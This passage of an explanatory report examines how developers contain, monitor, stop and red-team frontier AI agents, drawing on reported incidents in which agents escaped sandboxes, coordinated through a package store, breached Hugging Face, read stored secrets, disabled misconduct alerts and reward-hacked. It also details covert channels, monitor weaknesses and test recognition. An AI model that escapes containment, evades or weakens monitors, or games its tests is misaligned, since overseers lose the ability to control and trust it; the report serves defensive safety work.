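The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a harder problem because it wants to measure what an attacker could do, and real attackers have internet access. The institute reported three changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026): tighter internet controls, monitoring during the runs, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

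| | In place | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frontier training | No live internet; saved web content; sandboxes inside virtual machines; a perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster | Wider internet access when safeguards justify it; further hardening of the virtual machines |
| Anthropic, outside cyber evaluations | A hardened sandbox; no internet by default; access only to the model's API; keys kept outside; a configuration check before each evaluation | Guidance for work other than evaluations; separate practices for partners that use Mythos 5 |
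| AI Security Institute, its own evaluations | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; reassessed evaluation design | Security work after the first phase; resumption of its remaining evaluations |

The entries come from the organisations themselves and describe different kinds of work, so the table can't show whose environment is safest. It does show some agreement that internet access should be off by default. Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October post, according to The Vanguard USA.

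They differ more over exceptions. Under Anthropic's published test, when an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. This is better than an unspecified case-by-case decision because it gives the evaluator something to demonstrate. But it also makes the exception depend on the monitor when the network no longer offers much protection.

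No common standard yet settles such differences. In October, the AISI said it wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### Should developers disconnect the machines physically?

Every network control described so far is a setting or software, and both can be wrong. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, after the breach, security experts said standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest cyber abilities, and that air-gapped test environments may be essential. If no cable or radio link connects a cluster to an outside network, an agent can't reach the internet through a forgotten service or a DNS mistake. The September lapse could not have happened in such a cluster,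 and engineers would have far fewer indirect routes to trace.

Frontier training is badly suited to this kind of isolation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune, according to UNN, that research teams would in effect have to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else the machines are. He doubted that the security benefit would justify such a large burden on a company that did this alone. An OpenAI security engineer said that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. Each change would have to cross the gap by hand or through an approved transfer system, which would be another route to defend.

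Adler's objection is partly about competition. If every leading developer had to disconnect its clusters, none would fall behind the others by doing so. But the staff would still be in Iowa, and the engineer's objection would still apply in full.

Disconnection also leaves several problems unsolved. Agents inside the cluster could still escape their sandboxes, interfere with other runs or communicate through shared processors. The developer also still has to move software and tasks in and results out. A data diode, the one-way hardware that Keirstead mentioned, can handle some of this traffic. For example, logs could leave through a diode that lets nothing back in. Authentication usually needs messages in both directions, so the developer would have to run that service inside the cluster.

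The case for disconnection is much stronger for a single dangerous test than for a whole training programme. A benchmark such as ExploitGym has a fixed set of tasks, and staff can gather the software it needs beforehand. The developer could copy the tasks and software to a small, separate cluster, run the test and carry the results out. The cluster would need enough graphics processors to run the model, since a link to the usual model servers would end its isolation. This is expensive, but it disrupts one team instead of thousands of researchers.

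For training, putting the perimeter around the whole cluster and using saved web content is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer keeps the remaining connections few and treats each one as a possible way out.

Anthropic's rules allow outside evaluators only one connection, to the model's API, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers. An evaluator could remove that connection only by keeping a copy of the weights on its own disconnected machines. The test would then be less likely to harm outsiders over the internet, but Anthropic would have to rely on the evaluator's locks, staff and disposal of old disks to keep the model from being stolen.

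## How are runs watched and stopped?

Any barrier around a model can fail. It is still useful if breaking the next one takes the agent long enough for somebody to step in. Isolation therefore needs a second line: someone has to notice the breach and be able to end the run. The developer is in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time the agent needs to break what is left.

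In July 2026 OpenAI lost most of its time on deciding. In September it lost it on stopping.

### How an alert reaches a person

In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal numbers for worrying patterns as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

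OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

By late October the system had four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The activation detectors come first. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent reconstructs the case. For sensitive workloads, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

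Checking actions in several stages keeps the number of false alarms manageable, but each stage can also discard a dangerous action. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are dangerous, and that each stage flags 95 per cent of the dangerous actions it receives and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. One stage would flag 95 dangerous actions and about 20,000 harmless ones. Three stages in a row, if their errors are independent, would flag only about 86 dangerous actions and about 8 harmless ones.

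As a check on the first stage, OpenAI also forwards a random 5 per cent of the activity that the detectors don't flag. If the detectors always missed some kind of misconduct, it would have to occur about 60 times for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including an example (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The sample can therefore reveal repeated misconduct, but it would probably miss a single break-in.

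Even if everyone meets the targets, an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. On 11 July, Hugging Face's production credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after its systems first disclosed internal data. The first 30 minutes also start only when the system flags the concern. In frontier RL runs, the AI reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

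### Blocking the action first

Anthropic chose a faster response for its internal evaluations. It uses a classifier to look for aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, when it was too late to interrupt a break-in.

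A blocker has to allow or stop an action before its consequences are visible. Several steps in the July incident, such as leaving a note in a package store, would have looked harmless on their own. OpenAI's investigators can consider the whole sequence, but by then the action has happened. A developer can use both methods, blocking clearly harmful actions immediately and leaving ambiguous ones to a slower review.

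Blocking is harder to use in training, because the model learns from the outcome. If the classifier blocks the attempts it detects and the rest earn a reward, training favours attempts that the classifier can't detect. Anthropic modified its RL classifier to avoid this incentive, and kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them or a newer classifier was ready.

### The limits of written reasoning

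Monitors also read the chain of thought. In July, according to OpenAI, the models' chains of thought were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the graders. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including Anthropic's, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

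Developers try not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may simply stop writing it down. Anthropic found that configuration mistakes had caused a fraction of its runs to reward or penalise reasoning anyway, which contributed to its decision to freeze changes to its training environments for about a month from April.

Developers say they will therefore also rely on records of what the agent did, such as tool calls and network traffic, and on the model's internal activity. Anthropic is using methods that inspect a model's internal state in its investigation of the summer's incidents. One Anthropic method, summarised in *AI safety at the frontier*, trains one system to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. An accurate reconstruction shows that the words preserved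 information about the state, though a person could still misread them. OpenAI is still assessing whether its activation detectors can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Agents went on using the store. |
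| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation. |
| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found an unauthorised account and evidence of administrator-level control. | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
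| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the store. | Responders began stopping ExploitGym that day and had blocked all new launches by 20 July. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June case is the most troubling. Two weeks before the breach, the tool worked and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they let the evaluation continue. The August rule would have required them to pause it, since the alarm was real.

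On 5 July, staff treated the problem mainly as a fault in the store. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that agents in separate runs were communicating, although staff elsewhere had seen the message board in May and June. OpenAI has since promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to stop.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert that finally led responders to stop the evaluations came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began stopping them at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud. If the August rule had applied and the alert had paged staff immediately, a pause would have been due by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

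### Would the new monitors have caught it?

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. On 29 October, it reported that when it replayed the recorded behaviour, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

The replay is evidence that the monitors recognise this kind of attack. They would plausibly have helped, because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the July evaluations. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, but objects that monitoring treats the symptoms of misalignment rather than its cause.

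But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the replay is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle an attack that nobody has seen before. No outsider has published a check of the result. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged in March that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misconduct in open-ended real use. A replay also can't show that staff would have acted on the page, and in June they had a correct alert and carried on.

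OpenAI also claims more than its figures seem to support. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes its belief that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services". Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come at 22:38 on 9 July. Agents had already reached the internet on 8 July and run code in the Modal customer's application on the morning of 9 July. OpenAI was presumably counting from a later escape, because an alert half an hour after agents first reached the internet would have come about 76 hours before the Hugging Face breach. The replay supports the claim about Hugging Face better than the claim about external services in general.

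The September lapse was a fairer test because it happened during a live run. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

### Who can stop a run?

OpenAI's August rules let staff who are paged end the experiment themselves. If nobody answered the page, the run could continue. OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically after a short wait.

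In September the reviewer did acknowledge the alert, but the run "did not stop automatically as expected", according to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer responded. An unreliable automatic stop is dangerous partly because people may take the fact that a run is still going as a sign that it is safe.

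In July, OpenAI described a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user, who could let the model continue after a false alarm. That is convenient for everyday work, but after a serious alert, someone who isn't waiting for the result should decide whether the model may continue.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a job's access to its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job receives an identification number, which it must send with every request to a model. The inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room before producing any output. Once somebody orders a job to stop, the engine starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the engine stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

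Either a person or the monitor itself can order a run to stop, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request until the service returns. This already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the total response time, since they begin after a person or system has decided to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or stopped a job by mistake.

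### Keeping the switch out of reach

If the instruction to stop depends on code inside the sandbox, an agent that controls the sandbox can ignore it. Control Room avoids this by acting on the inference engine, which the agent needs to choose its next step. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, though, so responders also have to shut down its sandbox and close its network connections.

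Monitoring needs the same protection. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system for flagging misconduct and turned off its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A developer should therefore keep all agents, including those that write its internal software, out of the accounts that administer its monitors and its stopping mechanism.

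Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants to go further and build kill switches into the machines. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he points out that software safeguards are designed on the assumption that the hardware will follow instructions. A hardware switch could still work after an agent had taken over the software. But if it shut down a whole cluster, staff might hesitate to use it on a doubtful alert, so it makes more sense as a last resort.

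### An inner sandbox that leads to an off switch

A monitor has to catch an agent that may be trying to avoid it. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes giving the AI a reason to set off the alarm itself. Its main goal would be to shut itself down, and useful work would come second. It would run inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them.

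The developer makes the inner sandbox only strong enough that an escape would be a worrying sign, and the outer one as strong as possible. An AI that can't escape the inner sandbox continues its work, while a more capable one escapes and shuts itself down. The developer could also set up a public web page that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. If the AI gained open access to the internet, its best move would be to go straight to that page.

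Conitzer calls the basic argument "anything but watertight". His informal proof that it would prevent dangerous AI needs four strong assumptions:

- For every dangerous ability, the designers have provided a way out of the inner sandbox that takes less ability.
- Abilities grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can leave the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one.
- That system leaves and presses the switch immediately.
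- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The events of July give reason to doubt the last two. Conitzer warns that an AI previously trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its other work, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent. He also fears that developers would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work, much as OpenAI repaired its package store in July and resumed testing.

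The AI might also persuade people to act on its behalf without leaving the inner sandbox, which would mean the designers had made that sandbox too strong. Conitzer offers the design as an addition to other safeguards and warns against false confidence in it.

A developer can borrow part of the idea without changing the AI's goals. OpenAI's August plan includes "deception-based tripwires", which are traps that look useful to an intruder. For example, an attempt to use a false password could trigger an order to Control Room to end the run. This would catch only agents that tried to use the traps, and an agent that learned which passwords were false could avoid them.

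## How can a developer test whether the containment holds?

Traps, monitors and off switches matter once an agent has begun to break out, but a developer would rather find any weakness in the containment before the run starts. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators include several checks for this purpose.

### Checks before a run

The evaluator first confirms that the sandbox is sealed. A short program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside server, look up an outside website's address and call each supporting service. If the program gets a response it shouldn't, the evaluator doesn't start the run. Reading the settings can't replace this test, because a setting can look right and have no effect. The test would have exposed the open connection at Anthropic's partner, and probably OpenAI's DNS mistake of 20 September.

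Next, the model itself looks for weaknesses. Anthropic wants it to analyse the configuration first, without running anything, and then try to escape. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends that its partners test at length this way before the evaluation. If one attempt in 500 would find a flaw, 50 attempts have a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

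Ideally, these tests run inside a second sandbox, since a model that escapes would otherwise be on the host. SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape challenges from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, uses this design. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) explains that the model starts in a container inside a virtual machine and has to fetch a protected file from outside the container. The file lets testers confirm an escape without relying on the model's own report, since some models reported success before they had finished the task. The two sandboxes should also run different software, because a single flaw could otherwise let the model out of both.

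The evaluator then confirms that the task can be solved. In September, OpenAI's agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. It looked for another way to the outside only after its search tool returned nothing useful. An evaluator who had tried the task with the same tool might have noticed the problem. Evaluators can't do this check for some of the hardest hacking tasks, though, because nobody knows in advance whether they have a solution.

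The last check is whether the prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants evaluators to write these as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

A claim about the environment can be false, as it was at Anthropic's partner. If a model is told it has no internet access and then finds what looks like a live website, it has to doubt either the prompt or the website. Anthropic thinks the false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. The claim also doesn't forbid internet use, so a model that finds a connection breaks no rule by using it. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, and it gives the monitor a definite rule to enforce.

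Better wording can reduce the number of escape attempts, but clear limits did not stop OpenAI's agents in July.

### OpenAI's attack on its own environment

OpenAI ran a much larger test after the September lapse and described it on 23 October. It assembled teams of agents from some of its most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the teams used "hundreds of billions of tokens" in total. They worked on isolated copies of the company's research infrastructure built for the test.

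OpenAI gave the agents the infrastructure's source code, its configuration details and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. An agent in an ordinary run would have to discover most of this for itself, so the test favoured the attacker. Some tests also assumed that the inner defences had already failed. In those, the agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and OpenAI tested whether it could still reach the live internet.

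| Objective | What the agents found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the live internet | Flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection, each giving limited access | Patched the software, tightened network limits and told the vendors |
| Cross an internal security boundary | Escapes from virtual machines | Fixed flaws and began disclosing them to several microVM projects |
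| Communicate with an isolated agent | Four channels: the processor's cache, shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates in the offline web | Added checks for such communication to its monitoring |

The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. According to The Straits Times, they released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. A developer checking its software against public lists of known vulnerabilities would have missed this one.

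OpenAI's tests show that the four communication channels exist, which is what a defender needs to know, though most of the channels are slow. The tests are weak evidence of how often an agent would find a channel unprompted, because in most of them OpenAI pointed the agents at the channel or gave them a method for using it.

OpenAI's main conclusion was reassuring. In its statement, as reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". But the agents did get limited internet access through almost every connected service, so the barriers alone did not hold. OpenAI claims that the barriers and the monitors together would have made an easy, unnoticed exit impossible. That claim depends on somebody stopping the run after an alert, which took more than two hours in September.

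Testing on a copy was sensible because it avoided the risk of a successful attack on the real cluster. But a copy can miss mistakes in the original. If an engineer opened a connection by hand on the real cluster and never recorded it, the copy won't have it and the red team won't find it. The developer still needs to run the simple connection tests on the real machines.

A red team can also miss things. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its August pause partly to harden and red-team its research environments. A month later, a model got out through the DNS mistake. The August work may not have covered the part that failed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and restricted DNS requests to approved domains and record types.

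Anthropic's testing had a similar gap. It had been using its own models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but it now says this work didn't adequately cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where its summer incidents happened. It later searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used various misconfigurations.

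### Decoy targets

Red-teaming measures whether a model can escape containment when asked to. A developer also wants to know whether the model will try to escape unprompted.

OpenAI built a containment test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym. In a simulated environment, it surrounded each task with decoy targets: security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. It instructed the models to develop exploits, and its safeguards monitored them without intervening. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, which matters because a model that gave up at once would also have left the decoys alone.

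A second test used office tasks. Each run began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of the model's actions. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a misconfigured setting to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

OpenAI warns that the decoy figures don't describe normal use. The test deliberately combines the conditions that led to trouble in July. Most customers never ask a model to attack software, let alone give it a task that may be impossible, and the product has safeguards that can intervene, so Sol's rate in ordinary work is presumably far below 56 per cent.

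Astra's result of zero does not rule out misconduct elsewhere. A model may be able to tell that a network is simulated, and the decoys cover only some of the shortcuts it might take.

The number of tests also matters, but OpenAI's announcement gives percentages without it. Even a small number would be enough to show that Astra differs from Sol. If Astra shared Sol's 56 per cent rate, the chance of ten independent tests without an attempt would be 0.44¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. But ten tests would provide almost no evidence about whether Astra makes an attempt one time in a hundred.

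### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no breach. If *p* is again the chance of a breach in each one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, and statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that gives it less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

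(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 trials produce no breaches, the 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials can't establish that. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a training programme of 50,000 runs would have about 50 breaches.

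| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Expected breaches in 50,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 0.01 |

The last row gives the number of trials a developer would need to keep the overall risk across 50,000 runs below 1 per cent. That is 300 trials for every planned run, which no developer will carry out.

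Tests in which the model deliberately attacks the container are more efficient. For an ordinary run to end in a breach, the model has to try to escape and then succeed. Suppose a model tries in 1 run in 10,000, and that 3,000 deliberate attempts have all failed, so that at most 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The breach rate is then at most

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

and the risk over 50,000 runs is at most 0.5 per cent.

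This is the best statistical argument for red-teaming, but it depends heavily on how often the system tries to escape. Attempts were very frequent among the agents on OpenAI's message board in July. If nine runs in ten included an attempt, the same 3,000 clean tests would be consistent with about 45 breaches in 50,000 runs. A developer whose estimate assumes that the system rarely tries to escape has to measure the rate of attempts separately, under conditions as bad as the real ones.

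The number of trials can also be misleading, because copies of one model tend to try the same approaches. If 3,000 agents try only 30 different approaches in total, the developer has something closer to 30 trials, and the bound is 1 in 10. For the same reason, OpenAI's hundreds of billions of tokens don't convert directly into a value of *n*. Each repair also restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested the environment before it was changed.

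### When the bound stops applying

The calculation assumes that the next run will resemble the trials, so it fails if the next model is stronger. In March 2026, the models that attempted SandboxEscapeBench got out through common configuration mistakes, but they solved none of the challenges that required an attack on the kernel and found no new flaws. By October, OpenAI's agents were finding zero-days and breaking out of virtual machines. The exercises had different targets, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of progress, but anyone relying on the March result in October would have been badly wrong. Models also did better in March when they could use more tokens, so a model that failed to escape in testing could succeed in a real run that allows it more tokens.

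OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet. During training, a test in which one checkpoint failed to escape is out of date once the next checkpoint exists. But if a strong model has failed to break a container, a weaker one with the same information and time will probably fail too, so developers have reason to test with the strongest attacker available.

Changing the environment, like changing the model, can invalidate earlier trials. A new logging service or an extra permission can create an escape route that didn't exist during those trials. Anthropic's rule that evaluators verify the configuration before every evaluation addresses the simplest mistakes, but after larger changes the developer has to repeat the probing.

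Testing is hardest when the model can recognise the test, because more trials don't help. If it behaves well only while it thinks people are watching, 3 million supervised trials will reveal no more bad behaviour than 3,000. The developer can make the test look more like real work, or use transcripts from real runs, but it can't be sure that the model was fooled. Openly telling the model to attack the container avoids part of the problem, since the model already knows it is being tested. It could still sandbag by finding a way out and not reporting it.

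### Using one untrusted model to test another's sandbox

An obvious objection is that the developer contains a model it doesn't trust, then asks that model, or a close relative, whether the containment works. The attacker may share the contained model's blind spots and whatever character flaws made containment necessary.

The objection is correct when a model reports no flaws, but much weaker when it reports one. Engineers can reproduce and repair a reported flaw whatever the model's motives, though they do have to check it. In an early run of an OpenAI project on Linux, agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and human reviewers found that 20 had succeeded through a different flaw from the one assigned. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the company then tightened the task rules and added an independent check. An error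 rate of 10 per cent is tolerable when somebody can catch the errors, but nobody can check a report of "no flaws found" in the same way.

One partial remedy is to plant flaws and count how many the model reports. Suppose a developer plants 40, and the model reports 36 of them along with 18 real flaws. If it finds real flaws at the same 90 per cent rate, there are about 20 in total, and about two remain unreported. The true number is probably higher, because real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. A model that could distinguish planted flaws from real ones could also report every planted flaw and withhold a real one.

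The developer can add attackers that are less likely to fail in the same way, such as human experts or another company's model. Using another company's model means giving a competitor's system the plans of the developer's infrastructure, which few security teams would accept.

Supplying those plans is risky even when the developer uses its own models, and it goes against the 2017 containment guidelines, which advise keeping sensitive information from the system. But a test in which the attacker knows little is weak evidence that the containment holds. A reasonable compromise is to supply the plans but run the tests on isolated copies, as OpenAI did, then destroy the agents' working files and keep the transcripts out of later training data.

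Outsiders can find flaws that a company's own staff and models have missed. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also identified a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

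The review covered the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, so it doesn't refute what OpenAI said about its defences in October. It does affect how much to trust that statement, which is based on the assumption that the monitors would notice an escaping agent. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public.

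OpenAI has since made red-teaming continuous, as its November account of its safeguards describes, and uses the results in its safety cases.

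## How is containment justified to colleagues?

A developer also has to use red-team results to persuade its own researchers, who lose time and computing power to containment and, if it works, never see the harm it prevented.

### What researchers give up

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune, the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. It did not restart its largest planned RL run until 28 August. The lapse of 20 September led to a wider pause, which covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models, according to Business Standard. That pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the live internet.

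Anthropic's largest disruption came before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, because it was creating environments faster than it could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

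The company also began a security drive that April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and stopped developing most new product features. The reassignment was not a response to the summer's incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* makes it look like one by describing it alongside the pauses those incidents prompted.

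| Company | When | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, for about a month | Changes to production RL environments |
| Anthropic | From April; most teams had finished by early summer | The usual work of about 150 product engineers, and most new features |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, after the July breach | RL training of its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run |
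| Anthropic | Several weeks, after the July incidents | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models |
| OpenAI | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

Each team that Anthropic reassigned had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work. Such criteria are a good way to make the disruption bearable, because staff can see what will end it and work towards that.

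Monitoring uses computing power every day, even when nothing is paused. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it covers. The figure varies a lot between workloads, and it doesn't apply to all the company's computing. But if a team has a fixed allowance and uses it all to run and monitor models, only 100 of every 120 units go to research and the other 20 go to monitoring, so the team gets about 17 per cent less done.

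There is also a cost to the company as a whole. OpenAI later said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic, according to TechCrunch, delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incident. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge collections of text.)

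### The safety case

A developer should be able to explain in writing why a run may or may not go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests safety cases as a way to do so. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

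A safety case contains a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the claim is that agents in a certain cluster can't reach the internet, and the evidence is that a red team tried for a week and failed. The argument has to show that a week was long enough and that the red team was at least as capable as the agents in the planned run. People often leave the argument out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for supporting a claim about cyberattacks with evidence alone.

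The case should also include the conditions under which it lapses, such as a stronger checkpoint, an alert nobody can explain, or the end of the approved period. Otherwise the team will have to decide in the middle of a run, when stopping is most disruptive, whether its approval still holds.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. The proposal covers how a model learns as well as where it runs. The Indian Express reported that developers would clean up training data, penalise models that exploit their environments, and track how often models recognise a test, with thresholds for blocking the run. They would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. By November, according to The Insider, every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

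The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

Feakins and colleagues wrote about safety cases for AI in general six months before this proposal. Their main complaint is that developers tend to write the case only after they have finished the system and failed to find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer already meant to do. They see the same worry in the work of another critic, Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases make people reason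 worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

OpenAI's proposal partly answers the first complaint, since it applies during training. But because it covers only RL, it is more exposed to another of the objections, that separate cases for separate stages can miss how the stages affect one another. Paper safety is also a danger, because a rule that covers every agentic job will produce many documents, and busy researchers will probably copy most of them from earlier ones.

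### A short safety case for one run

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model on ExploitGym's 898 tasks over three days, in a cluster whose only outside connections are for logging and authentication. The developer claims that the chance of any agent harming an outsider is below 1 in 1,000. The case for this claim might have three steps (the figures below are invented).

| Step | Evidence | Lapses when |
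|---|---|---|
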